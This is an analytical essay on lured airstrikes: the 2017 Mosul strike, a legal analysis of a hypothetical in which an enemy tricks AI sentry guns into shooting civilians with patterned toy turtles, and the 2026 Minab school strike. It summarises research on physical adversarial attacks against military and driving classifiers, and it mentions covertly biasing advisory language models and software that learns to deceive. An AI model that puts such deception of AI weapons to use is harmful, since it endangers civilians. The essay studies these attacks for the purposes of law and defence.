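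The published descriptions of these directives mostly cover when troops may call in aircraft. Human Rights Watch had also asked for better checks on the ground before airstrikes, including checks that took into account "misinformation or disinformation from sources".

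## Mosul, 2017: the charge that Islamic State baited an airstrike

On the morning of 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one bomb on a house in al-Jadida, a district of west Mosul in northern Iraq. The house collapsed on the families sheltering inside, killing more than 100 civilians. A US-led coalition was helping Iraqi forces retake the city from Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized it in 2014. Within two weeks, a coalition spokesman accused the group of baiting airstrikes on hidden civilians. The suspected cue for the Mosul strike was gunfire, whereas at Azizabad it was an informant's tip. The attackers in Mosul were mistaken about who else was in the building.

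### Two snipers and one bomb

Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the military's inquiry, gave the official account in his *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017). Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service, an elite force, had held the same front line in al-Jadida for three days against 35 to 40 Islamic State fighters before starting to advance at about seven in the morning. During the assault, its observers reported two snipers firing from the second storey of a house, and Iraqi commanders asked for an airstrike.

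The request went to a coalition strike cell in Erbil, whose staff checked intelligence on the enemy and past reports of where civilians lived. The officer in charge chose a GBU-38, a 500-pound guided bomb containing 192 pounds of explosive, with a delayed fuse. He expected it to damage only the second floor. The bomb hit at 8.24, in the sixth of 81 coalition attacks supporting the Iraqi advance that day.

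Isler found that 101 civilians sheltering on the lower two floors died, along with the two snipers and four civilians in the house next door. Another 36 civilians may have been on those floors, but he could not establish what had happened to them. According to Isler, neither the Iraqis nor the coalition knew that any civilians were inside.

### The charge and the video

The first official explanations did not mention bait. Rudaw reported that Iraq's Joint Command blamed the deaths on a huge car bomb and said that all the walls had been rigged with bombs and that there was no sign of an airstrike on the house. On 28 March the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, said in a briefing published by the Department of Defense (2017) that there was "at least a fair chance" the coalition was responsible. He said he had also heard that Islamic State might have trapped people in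 the house and rigged it to explode, and that several of these explanations could be true at once.

Two days later the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, said that Islamic State had moved on from human shields to "something much more sinister" (Cronk, 2017, *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation*). He said the group was "smuggling civilians into buildings so we won't see them" in order to "bait the coalition to attack". According to Stars and Stripes (2017), he said this had happened at least three times. He thought the group wanted to exploit the public outcry and deter later strikes. He made the charge on the same day he announced the formal investigation into the al-Jadida deaths, before anyone had finished establishing the facts.

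Scrocca's evidence was a surveillance video from 29 March, 12 days after the al-Jadida strike. He said it showed armed men forcing civilians into a building, killing one who resisted, and then using the building to fight Iraqi troops. In April, the Pentagon released a two-minute excerpt from more than an hour of footage. It admitted in its news release that the video "cannot portray intent", and officials were not certain that the people in it were hostages, as Military Times' *The Pentagon says this video shows ISIS using sinister new tactics* (2017) reported. American forces saw the civilians go in and decided not to strike.

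If the video shows what Scrocca described, Islamic State was willing to fight from a building full of captives. But the coalition held its fire, which is the effect a human shield is meant to have. The video also can't show who was in the al-Jadida house on 17 March, or why they were there.

Other incidents from those weeks make the charge more plausible. Townsend said the Counter Terrorism Service had reported finding two houses rigged with explosives and freeing all the hostages inside unharmed, 45 from one and 25 from the other. UN News' *Mosul* (2017) describes a strike on 22 March in another district, Rajm Hadid, in which a seven-year-old girl died. Islamic State had reportedly filled a house there with local people and fired rocket-propelled grenades from it. The UN called the group's general practice human shielding, but HuffPost reported that the UN human rights chief also urged Iraqi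 and coalition forces to "avoid this trap".

### What the investigation found

Isler's evidence for a second explosion was physical. Bomb-disposal experts found traces of PETN and nitroglycerin, neither of which matched the contents of the American bomb. The bomb had come through the roof at the front of the house, but the crater and the worst damage were at the back. Isler's experts calculated that the bomb alone would have damaged no more than a fifth of the building. He concluded that it had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted on the second storey at the back. These weighed at least 768 pounds, more than four times as much as the explosive in the bomb, and caused "the vast majority" of the deaths in the house.

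This is fairly strong evidence, but in the published summary Isler puts the snipers in the southwest corner and the bomb's entry point at the northern end, and does not explain the mismatch. The bomb may have missed the corner. According to Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* (2017), only about half of GPS-guided bombs land within ten metres of where they are aimed. But the case for a second explosion depends partly on the distance between the entry point and the crater, so it would help to know how Isler determined the entry point.

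Isler's written summary finds that Islamic State "deliberately staged" explosives in a house where it knew civilians were sheltering, but it does not accuse the group of trying to draw an airstrike. He later went further at a Pentagon briefing, saying the militants had "put a lot of work into this setup", and investigators believed they had placed the snipers at the house to attract a strike, according to WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion*.

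Isler's main argument for baiting, according to Military Times' *U.S. military* (2017), was that the house made a poor sniper position because larger buildings nearby had better views. This is weak evidence, since snipers may choose a less obvious building to reduce the risk of an airstrike. Isler also said the strike was necessary because these snipers were hitting Iraqi troops effectively and would have caused "unacceptable levels of casualties". Both claims could be true, but the better the position worked for the snipers, the less a hidden motive is needed to explain why they chose it.

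Some press reports then went beyond Isler's findings. Fox News reported that, according to the investigation, militants had put the civilians in the basement. Isler had found that the civilians went there voluntarily, after fighters drove them from their homes and a well-known neighbour invited them in.

### What the residents said

Several weeks before Isler published his findings, seven witnesses rejected the bait story in Associated Press' *Witnesses* (2017). The seven, who included neighbours and people who had stayed in the house, all said that nobody had been forced inside and that the militants had not rigged the building. Its owner, a businessman called Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, had taken in everyone who came. "I can't turn people away," he told a neighbour the evening before the strike.

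Ali Zanoun, one of two survivors from the building, lost more than 20 relatives and spent five days under the rubble. He said there had never been armed men in the house, although he had once seen a sniper on a roof about 300 metres away. Residents thought a sniper was unlikely to have used the house because it had only two storeys and was not on a main road. Isler also considered it a poor position but drew the opposite conclusion.

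Other accounts do put a gunman there. One man told the AP he had heard that a single fighter fired a few rounds from the roof and ran. AFP quoted a bereaved resident who had heard there were two snipers. A survivor told Human Rights Watch (2017) that he himself had seen one fighter passing through the building shortly before the explosion.

| Account | Fighters in the house | How the civilians got there | Planted explosives |
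|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses cited by UN News, 28 March | Snipers were the reported target | Islamic State forced in at least 140 | Yes |
| Witnesses interviewed by Human Rights Watch, late March | One, passing through | They moved to a friend's home after Islamic State ordered them out of theirs | One man saw no sign of any up to 15 March |
| Witnesses interviewed by Associated Press, 2 May | None, apart from the rumour of a gunman on the roof | The owner took them in | No |
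| Isler, published 25 May | Two snipers | They accepted a neighbour's invitation | Yes, more than four times the bomb's explosive content |

Residents still disputed the findings after Isler's report came out. "There were no explosives in the house, only families," a man who had sheltered across the street told the Associated Press. Hundreds of pounds of explosives would have been hard to hide in a small house packed with people. But militants had knocked holes in the walls between buildings, and Isler thought they used these to move weapons and equipment unseen. They might have brought in the explosives late on 16 March, after some of the witnesses had left. Zanoun was there that night, though, and his testimony is the hardest to reconcile with Isler's account.

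Outsiders had little chance to investigate. Iraqi troops turned Human Rights Watch away from the site on 26 March, and told the few journalists who got in to leave within 30 minutes. Basma Baseem, the head of Mosul's local council, said Iraqi forces barred her from west Mosul after she accused the coalition of a massacre. But in Hennessy-Fiske and Hennigan's *"Daesh" Traps People in Homes and Uses Snipers to Draw Airstrikes* (2017), she also described the combination of trapped families and rooftop snipers as "like a trap", so she had no obvious wish to excuse either side.

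### A warning to leave

If Isler was right about the explosives, Islamic State could have planted them for use against Iraqi troops rather than as bait for an airstrike. A resident of another district told Amnesty International that fighters had ordered people out of the homes nearest the front line, then mined those homes because Iraqi troops would reach them first. The house in al-Jadida was also in the path of an Iraqi advance.

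A warning the night before fits that explanation better than baiting does. The next-door neighbour told Isler's investigators that fighters had advised him to take his family north by the morning of 17 March and said that if they stayed, what happened would not be Islamic State's fault. The owner of a damaged smaller house gave Human Rights Watch a similar account. He said a fighter had told both him and the owner of the big house that everyone should leave before morning, and that the people inside were getting ready to go when the explosion happened.

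If Islamic State needed the house full of civilians, it had no reason to tell the owner to empty it. The fighter who told him may have acted on his own, or wanted an excuse ready. But the simpler explanation is that the militants were preparing to fight from the house, or to blow it up as troops arrived, and did not much care who was still inside. That would be a grave crime against the families, but not an attempt to lure a strike.

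The evidence supports a second explosion and makes it likely that Islamic State knew about the civilians. It does not prove that the group wanted the coalition to bomb them.

### Why a lure needs hidden civilians

Scrocca's distinction between baiting and shielding is sound, even if al-Jadida is a doubtful example of it. Shielding works only if the attacker knows that civilians are present, while baiting works only if he sees the gunman but not the families, at least until the bomb has fallen.

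Islamic State used civilian deaths as propaganda. Hennessy-Fiske and Hennigan report that it posted photos of dead women and children on social media every day and circulated a claim that 1,800 civilians had died in Mosul.

Islamic State fighters who hoped to survive also had good reason to want the civilians around them to be seen. Coalition or Iraqi leaflets had told some residents to hang children's clothes on their roofs to mark family homes. One man told Amnesty that Islamic State hid among families because American planes would not bomb a house with clothes on the roof, though another said a rocket had hit his house despite the clothes.

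In al-Jadida, families went indoors because of the fighting, and many went down to the basement because it seemed the safest place. That nobody saw them does not prove that someone hid them, and "smuggling" is the wrong word for how they got there. If there was a lure, the militants created it by adding snipers and explosives to a house that was already full of civilians.

Residents described a more common pattern, similar to the use of mortars at Koševo hospital in Sarajevo. Fighters climbed to a roof, fired and left through a hole in the wall, and about 15 minutes later a strike hit the house. Amnesty documented an attack in the al-Thawra district an hour after a fighter had walked through a house sheltering 104 people, two of whom died. Fighters could exploit such delays to lure a strike onto civilians or only to save themselves.

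### Bait as an excuse

An attacker has a strong reason to claim it was baited, whether or not it was. Military Times counted at least seven senior Pentagon officials who publicly addressed the accusations over al-Jadida. It described the release of the video as part of a series of efforts to blame Islamic State for rising civilian deaths.

The claim also draws attention away from what the coalition could have found out. Isler said that Iraqi observers had blind spots and that bad weather prevented drone surveillance on 15 and 16 March. But according to a man who stayed in the house, about 140 people had already arrived by 15 March, so the weather cannot explain why nobody noticed most of them. The coalition had also seen militants expel families from homes in the district, and those families would have needed shelter elsewhere.

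Accounts also differ on how long the attackers had to check the house. In Isler's written account, the Iraqis spotted the snipers during an assault that began less than an hour and a half before the bomb fell. WEIS Radio reports that the Iraqis had been taking fire from the house for days and had watched it for two, which would have left time for a closer look.

Amnesty International's *Mosul, Iraq* argues that the coalition should have expected civilians in any case, because the Iraqi authorities had told people by radio and leaflet to stay at home. A later Amnesty report calls a 500-pound bomb excessive for two snipers on a building "full of civilians". The officer who approved the bomb said he did not know the building was full, so Amnesty's objection depends on what he should have assumed. In a crowded city whose residents had been told to stay indoors, he had good reason to assume some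 people were inside. Amnesty could not confirm a second explosion, but its criticism of the choice of bomb does not depend on one.

Human Rights Watch focused on how the coalition approved strikes. A December 2016 directive had ended the requirement that a strike cell in Baghdad clear each one. Scrocca said the change let certain officers in the field direct strikes in response to fighting as it happened, which was how most strikes in Mosul arose. The military denied that the change had lowered standards or added to civilian deaths. The cell in Erbil did review the al-Jadida strike, and it isn't clear that a second cell would have noticed families whom observers at the scene had missed. But a second review would have taken time, and officials had said the change was meant to remove "unnecessary delay".

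A strike can be both baited and careless, since a lure only succeeds if the attacker's checks fail. If Scrocca believed his own charge, the coalition had more reason to check its targets closely. He said on 30 March that the coalition had suspected the tactic for "the last couple of weeks", which goes back to about the time of the strike.

### What the coalition changed

Scrocca said the coalition had adjusted its procedures but would not say how. By late May it had new drone tactics for spotting civilians whom Islamic State was using as shields. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, told reporters his forces now used layers of surveillance drones to help find targets and had borrowed methods from the fighting in Sirte, Libya. The rules of engagement stayed the same.

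Isler's investigation also recommended a dedicated team to work with Iraqi civil defence crews on reports of civilian deaths. According to the Associated Press, only two American officers, based in Kuwait, had been handling every such report from Iraq and Syria. The number later rose to seven, but none went into Mosul.

The outcry over al-Jadida did not stop the bombing, whether or not Islamic State had hoped it would, and human rights groups saw too little improvement in the strikes. In June Human Rights Watch (2017) documented seven attacks by Iraqi or coalition forces in west Mosul between February and April that killed at least 44 civilians. In one neighbourhood it counted more than 380 impact sites from large bombs between 8 March and 26 April. In a July report, Amnesty accused both forces of failing to adapt to an enemy that was plainly surrounding itself with civilians.

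Iraqi officials demanded compensation for the families of the dead. A coalition spokesman told Human Rights Watch that the coalition had made two condolence payments since its campaign began in 2014.

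## The turtle scenario: tricking an AI weapon, and who is liable in law

At Azizabad and in Mosul, people decided to fire, so any deception had to fool them. In Jonathan Kwik's scenario about toy turtles, from his Lieber Institute article, no person makes that decision. A country called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI sentry guns, which have never misidentified a villager as an enemy soldier. One Friday the guns kill dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. Every victim was holding a turtle figurine that a vendor had handed out that morning. The media outcry forces Alpha to retire the guns. Weeks later, its investigators find evidence that its opponent, Beta, made the figurines and smuggled them into the town. A pattern on the shells, invisible to people, had made the guns classify the turtles as rifles.

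### What Beta gains

Kwik lists six uses for tricks against military AI, and the massacre achieves two of them for Beta. The deaths damage Alpha's legitimacy, and they also make Alpha distrust the guns and doubt whether it can still use them lawfully. Because Beta needs no AI weapons of its own to do this, Kwik thinks such tricks could appeal to poor insurgents as much as to well-equipped armies.

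These two rewards call for different tricks. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a longer article on the same subject, notes that an army may withdraw a weapon because it makes too many errors of any kind. Random errors are also easier to cause than one particular error. If Beta only wanted the guns withdrawn, it could just make them unreliable, so trying to get villagers shot makes sense only if it also wants the outrage.

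The outrage might not last, though. By the earlier reasoning from Humphreys's model, a lure benefits the side that set it only while the public does not suspect a trick, and Kwik ends his story just as Alpha discovers this one. Alpha could then show journalists the turtles, which would be better proof than the coalition had of baiting in Mosul. Beta would have to explain why it had tricked its enemy's guns into shooting villagers. Beta could still benefit if Alpha kept the discovery secret, or if the victims' families refused to believe it.

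The story also depends on a gun that shoots anyone who seems to be carrying a rifle. Many civilians in countries at war, such as Afghanistan, own weapons, so a gun with such a simple rule would endanger villagers even if Beta did nothing.

### The turtle that a classifier took for a rifle

The turtle in the scenario is based on a real object. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) printed a turtle at MIT and photographed it 100 times from many angles. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognised a turtle in two. The classifier easily recognised an ordinary printed turtle. The team also made a baseball that the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 photos out of 100.

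Earlier tricks of this kind had often stopped working when the camera moved, and some researchers had concluded from this that real systems were safe. The turtle showed that a solid object could fool a classifier from most angles. The team had picked "rifle" at random from the classifier's list of labels, which makes the result more worrying because the false label did not need to have anything in common with the object.

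But the conditions made the classifier easier to fool. The researchers had full access to it, and it dated from 2015 and only had to choose a label for each photo. A sentry gun has to find objects in a busy scene and work out who is carrying them, while everyone is moving. The team photographed a turtle but did not test whether a person holding one would look armed. The experiment therefore supports the part of Kwik's story about the pattern, but not the part about the shooting. His claim that the incident "could take place today" goes further than the evidence he cites.

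### Why such tricks are hard to carry out in the field

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines how much of this academic work should concern the Pentagon. The researchers imagined an enemy trying to hide something valuable from AI systems that analyse camera footage, radar images and intercepted speech.

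For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property and filmed it from a drone. On a computer, their patterns had cut detection to almost nothing. Printed versions confused the software at low altitude, but above about 100 feet the camera couldn't make out the pattern clearly. Real surveillance aircraft watch from much farther away, where the team estimated a pattern might have to be as big as a football field to work. The enemy also can't choose the aircraft's viewing angle.

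Simpler deceptions sometimes worked better. In the speech test, the software identified 82 per cent of speakers. A sophisticated attack, tested under conditions that favoured the attacker, cut this to 70 per cent, while crudely degrading the recording cut it to 32 per cent. An enemy who can get a better result by simpler means has little reason to study the other side's software. At Azizabad, for instance, a false tip would have required no knowledge of software.

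In a small test on simple pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping a classifier secret gave it little protection. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy from 73 per cent to 8, and one who had to guess its design and build his own training data still cut it to 18. But both attackers could alter every pixel of the image, which nobody can do with a figurine. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had reported only their best examples.

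RAND's conclusions apply only partly to the turtles, because the study deliberately left out tricks that make software detect a target where there is none, and some of its reassurances are weaker for a lure. Hiding a vehicle requires fooling the software almost all the time. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a trick with a 99 per cent success rate would still reveal the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. A false target has to last only until the weapon fires. Distance also matters less to a sentry gun beside a road than to a high-flying aircraft. The team takes some comfort in an army's ability to retrain its software once it discovers a trick, but a trick that works only once may be enough for propaganda.

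In other ways a lure is harder than concealment, because it needs one specific wrong label, whereas someone hiding a tank can use any wrong label. RAND's main recommendation, to combine different kinds of sensor, also helps against both, since a printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't fool a radar. But the sensors have to be combined well. In 2018 an Uber test car with three types of sensor killed a pedestrian in Arizona, though nobody had tried to deceive it. Its software had changed its classification of her at least six times in under six seconds, each time discarding its record of where she had been going.

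### What newer tests add

Later experiments have produced differing results on how much of the effect survives outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the arrangement that worked best on a computer did not work best in real footage. Even so, their most effective printed pattern cut the detector's score for a car to about 20–34 per cent of its normal level. Like the MIT team, they had full knowledge of the software.

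*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) detected no effect from printed decals seen from the air. This is weaker evidence that decals fail than it sounds, because the test could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, and the simulation had predicted only 12.1 per cent.

By contrast, *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a printed pattern did nearly as well as a digital one, reducing an undefended aerial detector's confidence to 0.01. A detector with special training kept its confidence at 0.75. The defence therefore seems to matter at least as much as the trick, and an outsider is unlikely to know which defences an army uses.

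These three studies all deal with hiding vehicles. The closest evidence on false targets comes from research on driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial systems against published attacks, some of which make a car detect a road sign that isn't there. The attacks succeeded every time against certain functions but did not carry over to others, and overall they performed much worse than expected. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists the difference between digital and physical results among the field's persistent problems, although it cites one technique that worked more than 85 per cent of the time in real settings.

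A turtle-style lure is therefore possible in principle, but none of these experiments used a harmless object to make a military system identify a person as armed. Beta would need to know a lot about a particular gun, and Alpha would have to let one camera decide when to shoot. False tips and real gunfire are probably greater risks for an army worried about lured strikes.

### Who controls a weapon that has been fooled

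Most deception in war is legal. *Scenario 15*, part of a legal toolkit from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permissible ruses. Kwik notes that if a ruse sends a bomb astray, the strike still counts as an attack by the side that dropped the bomb.

Hacking a weapon is different from tricking it, because someone who takes over an enemy drone and shoots civilians with it is plainly the attacker. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 statement of the law by experts, a person who seizes control of a weapon is responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long.

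The turtle trick falls somewhere between a ruse and a hijacking. Beta cannot aim the guns, switch them off or see what label they give a figurine. Alpha put the guns there but does not know that the pattern exists. Each can plausibly say that it had too little control to protect the villagers. Kwik worries less about the trial afterwards than about what happens before the shooting, because if neither side thinks of itself as the attacker, neither will check the targets or weigh the harm to civilians.

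The *Oslo Manual* also covers partial interference, though it was written for cyber operations and is not binding. Under it, responsibility passes to the person interfering if he chooses what the weapon will hit, or intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If he only foresees indiscriminate fire, he may breach a general duty of care, but the weapon's owner remains the attacker. If the two sides are still fighting for control of the weapon, the experts thought it might be impossible to hold either responsible.

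### How handing out toys can be an attack

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Handing out toys is not violent. Cyber operations raised the same problem because they consist of harmless-looking data, and many lawyers now look at the consequences instead. On that view, an operation is an attack if it will foreseeably kill or injure people or destroy things. Kwik applies the same reasoning to tricks against AI and asks what the deceiver wanted and knew.

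| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the trick itself an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's weapon to hit the enemy's own forces | A gun takes friendly tanks for hostile ones | Yes |
| The weapon to hit civilians | The turtles | Yes |
| The weapon to waste its shots, whatever it hits | A swarm of drones fires at anything except the deceiver's column | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee the harm |
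| The weapon to become unreliable | Its accuracy drops across the board | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee the harm |
| The weapon to overlook his own forces | Software fails to notice his soldiers | Usually not |

Beta's case is simple on this test, because Beta wanted the villagers shot. Kwik concludes that Beta attacked them with Alpha's guns by handing out the turtles. Article 51(2) of the protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack, so Beta broke it. Article 85(3)(a) makes the same act a war crime if the attacker did it wilfully and caused death or serious injury. Kwik says only that Beta "perhaps could be liable" under this article, and the caution is sensible, since a court would have to convict particular people. The planner who knew what the turtles would do is an obvious defendant, unlike a vendor who thought he was giving away toys.

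If the guns had ignored the turtles, Beta would still have broken article 51(2) on Kwik's reasoning, because he counts a failed attack as an attack if the attacker directly intended the violence. But article 85(3)(a) would not apply, because there would be no victims.

The villagers live under Alpha's occupation and may well be Beta's own citizens, a complication Kwik does not address. It sounds odd to call shooting them violence "against the adversary". The treaty partly resolves this by applying its rules on attacks to a party's own territory when the enemy controls it, and by protecting civilians there whatever their citizenship. It would also be strange if Beta could lawfully treat its own citizens in ways it may not treat Alpha's.

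The protocol covers wars between states, including occupations. The United States has never joined it, and most of the groups accused of luring strikes, such as the Taliban and Islamic State, were fighting other kinds of war. Their leaders could still be liable if, as Kwik argues, the trick is an attack, because the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally in civil wars too.

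### Intending the deaths or only foreseeing them

Kwik and the *Oslo Manual* agree about Beta but disagree about a deceiver who does not want the weapon to start firing indiscriminately, though he could reasonably foresee that it would. Kwik would treat this deceiver as the attacker. He argues that somebody should have the duty to consider the civilians, and the weapon's owner often cannot notice the trick in time, while the deceiver knows about it.

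But ordinary defence can also send weapons in new directions. In his August 2026 Lieber Institute article, William Boothby mentions that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, electronic warfare makes incoming missiles miss. A defender who diverts a missile over a city can foresee that it may come down on someone. Boothby thinks it would be hard to call this an attack if the defender did not choose a new target, and that the violence would still be attributable to the side that fired. But he sees a strong argument for treating the defender as the attacker if they take complete control of the missile and then do harm with it.

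Kwik accepts that responsibility does not pass to defenders when the results are very uncertain. He also thinks that someone who tampers with software long before it is used is less likely to foresee a particular death. But a defender under fire cannot easily judge whether the results are uncertain enough. For lured strikes, it seems safer to distinguish between wanting civilian deaths and merely foreseeing them, and Beta wants them. Boothby says that the cases between complete control and mere deflection remain unsettled. Kwik has funding for a research project on these cases, and according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*, he is also helping to draft a manual on AI in warfare, a project that runs until 2027.

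Proving intent would be hard under either approach. Kwik suggests inferring it from the design of the trick. If the deceiver could decide exactly when the weapon would go wrong and what it would hit, he very probably wanted the result. The turtles would be strong evidence that somebody meant to fool the guns, and the choice of a crowded market would suggest he meant people to die. But the deceiver could remove the turtles after the shooting, and probably only Alpha can examine its own software. Outsiders would have to trust Alpha, the side with the most to gain from being believed, just as they had to trust an interested party over the unpublished intelligence about Azizabad.

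### Why perfidy is the wrong charge

Perfidy involves a false claim to legal protection, as when a soldier pretends to surrender and then shoots the enemy who has lowered his rifle. Using the turtles to trick a weapon into killing civilians doesn't fit that rule, because the turtles make people whom the law protects look like lawful targets.

CCDCOE's toolkit contains a similar case. One army hacks the other's tracking system and swaps the markers, so that friendly troops look hostile and hostile troops look friendly. The confused pilots call off an air strike, and their own side suffers heavy casualties. The toolkit concludes that this is not perfidy, because the law of war gives soldiers no protection against fire from their own side, so the hackers did not deceive anyone about legal protection.

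Perfidy also requires the deceiver to kill, injure or capture an adversary, but Beta's victims are villagers. In another of CCDCOE's examples, an army sends a false message through a Red Cross app so that crowds of civilians block a bridge. The army deceives civilians, not the enemy, and CCDCOE again finds no perfidy, although the army has probably misused the Red Cross name.

The turtles also raise the question of whether anyone can betray a machine's confidence, which lawyers are now debating. Kwik argued in 2024 that the rule refers to a human being, because a machine only executes its programming. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), he, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei take a broader view. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. An AI system classifies it as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second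 system accepts this. Minutes later, the convoy launches armed drones and kills the defenders. No person believed anything false, but the three authors would still call this perfidy, because the software did what a deceived soldier would have done.

Their best argument is that if the law allowed enemies to trick weapons by imitating ambulances, armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore signs of protection. The more carefully an army programs its weapons to spare ambulances, the more easily an enemy can exploit them this way. CCDCOE discusses a scenario in which hackers kill a commander by posing as his medical provider and making his insulin pump give him an overdose. Some experts think that fooling the pump is enough for perfidy, while others insist that a person has to be deceived.

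Even if everyone accepted the broader view, Beta would not be guilty of perfidy. That view would settle whether a machine can be a victim of deception, but the turtles would still give a false sign of danger instead of protection. White and his co-authors also limit their argument to deliberate bad faith by the people who design or operate a system. They leave open what should happen if an AI system discovers such a trick by itself. Kwik's test for attacks has the same difficulty, since it depends on what someone knew or wanted. A state could claim that its software had learned to deceive without anyone intending it, and the article warns that checking this would probably require access to the system.

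### Human shields and a party's own civilians

The ban on human shields doesn't fit much better. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to make a place "immune from military operations". Schmitt explains in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* that a commander breaks this rule only if he intends to shield something. Troops who retreat along a road full of refugees are not using shields unless they deliberately mix with the refugees to avoid attack. Beta has nothing to shield and wants the guns to fire.

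Article 51(7) also forbids using civilians to "favour or impede military operations", and a prosecutor might argue that Beta used the villagers to impede Alpha's operations. But this phrase comes after the words about immunity and seems to depend on them. The argument would work better against fighters who shoot from an occupied house and don't care whether the families inside deter the enemy or die.

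Article 58 requires a party to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, for instance by moving them away from military targets where feasible. This could apply to an armed group that lures fire onto a town it holds. It hardly restrains Beta, because the duty covers only territory under a force's effective control, and in Kwik's story Alpha controls the town. Schmitt also notes that breaking article 58 is not a war crime.

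If handing out the turtles did not count as an attack, only more general duties would apply. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations, not just their attacks, only against military objectives, and article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians. Kwik argues that these duties would still forbid Beta to release a trick that would obviously set off a massacre in a crowded street. But Beta would have no duty to weigh the likely civilian deaths against its military gain, and a prosecutor could not bring the serious charge under article 85(3)(a).

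### When the machine only advises

Now suppose that Alpha's software only marks the villagers as armed, and an officer looks at the screen and approves the shooting. In his Lieber Institute article, Kwik finds this case harder because the trick is no longer the immediate cause of the deaths. It influences a person, who then decides. Kwik leaves open whether the officer acted reasonably in following the software's advice, and whether Beta could have foreseen that the officer would follow it.

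Kwik's own test suggests that a deliberate lure is an attack by the deceiver, even if a human operator approves the strike. In the longer article, he considers a trick that distorts what an operator sees, so that the operator approves a strike on his own side's base. Kwik treats this as an attack by the deceiver, just as if the weapon had acted alone. The same reasoning applies if the victims are civilians. The villagers die in both cases, and Beta has the same purpose whether it has to fool only the gun or an officer as well.

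Deceiving a person into doing harm is an old way to commit a crime, and it needs no special theory of AI. If someone at Azizabad lied to get mourners killed, he could hardly defend himself by saying that an American officer had approved the raid. The argument against holding Beta liable is that a person can refuse. Kwik gives the example of a tank crew that obeys a fake radio order to shoot its own troops and also kills several people at a market. Most people would blame the crew for believing the order. But that order is absurd, and an officer who sees a clear warning of armed men has a much better excuse. It would also be odd if a more convincing lie made the liar less responsible.

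A British deception in the Second World War gives another reason to reserve the charge of attacking civilians for deceivers who want civilians to die, rather than extend it to those who merely foresee the harm. Kwik recalls that the British fed Germany false reports, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. He presumes that the British aim was to keep the bombs away from military targets. German commanders made the decisions, but the British could probably foresee that some bombs would land on homes. If foreseeing this were enough for the charge, the British would have been attacking their own civilians, and few people would describe it that way.

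Having an officer in the chain strengthens a case of perfidy when the trick involves false protection. If software output leads him to believe that an enemy column belongs to the Red Cross and he calls off a strike, a person has been deceived, and Kwik accepts that the rule then fits more easily. The rule still doesn't fit the turtle scenario, because there the officer comes to believe that he may attack.

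Language models that advise officers make foreseeability harder to judge. Someone who secretly biases such a model may not know which officer will consult it, which village the question will concern, or whether the officer will follow its advice. The more time and decisions that separate the biasing from an attack, the weaker the case that the deceiver attacked anyone in particular, though he could still have failed to take constant care to spare civilians.

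If someone lures a careless officer into approving a strike, both of them could be responsible, and neither one's fault excuses the other.

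## Minab, 2026: a school struck with AI-assisted targeting

There is no known credible allegation that Iran lured the United States into striking a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, although a search devoted to that question might find one. President Donald Trump blamed Iran for the deaths, but he suggested that Iran had fired the missile itself. The strike is still worth comparing with the alleged lures because American forces that relied heavily on automated targeting hit a school on the basis of false information, and enough has since become public to show how that information went uncorrected and how Iran used the deaths.

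### The morning of 28 February

The American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that morning, local time, according to American officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). The provincial governor said missiles hit the school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, an hour later. Children were in class. The school was on the edge of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, republished by The Business Standard). The line took in the school and several other buildings, which suggests a planned attack on the whole compound.

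According to Airwars (2026), at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy next door, killing at least 157 people. Its researchers spent months identifying the victims by name, as Airwars describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. They found 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead. Early press reports gave at least 165 or 175, and Iranian state media gave 168. If Airwars found nearly everyone, the Iranian media's figure was about 7 per cent too high. The gap was much larger at Azizabad, where the highest count was nearly three times the final American one.

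### A database entry nobody corrected

American databases listed the site as military. The entry was probably right at first, since the school's land used to be part of the base. By 2017, new walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. These details come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post, hostile to the Trump administration, that summarises Bloomberg's September account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

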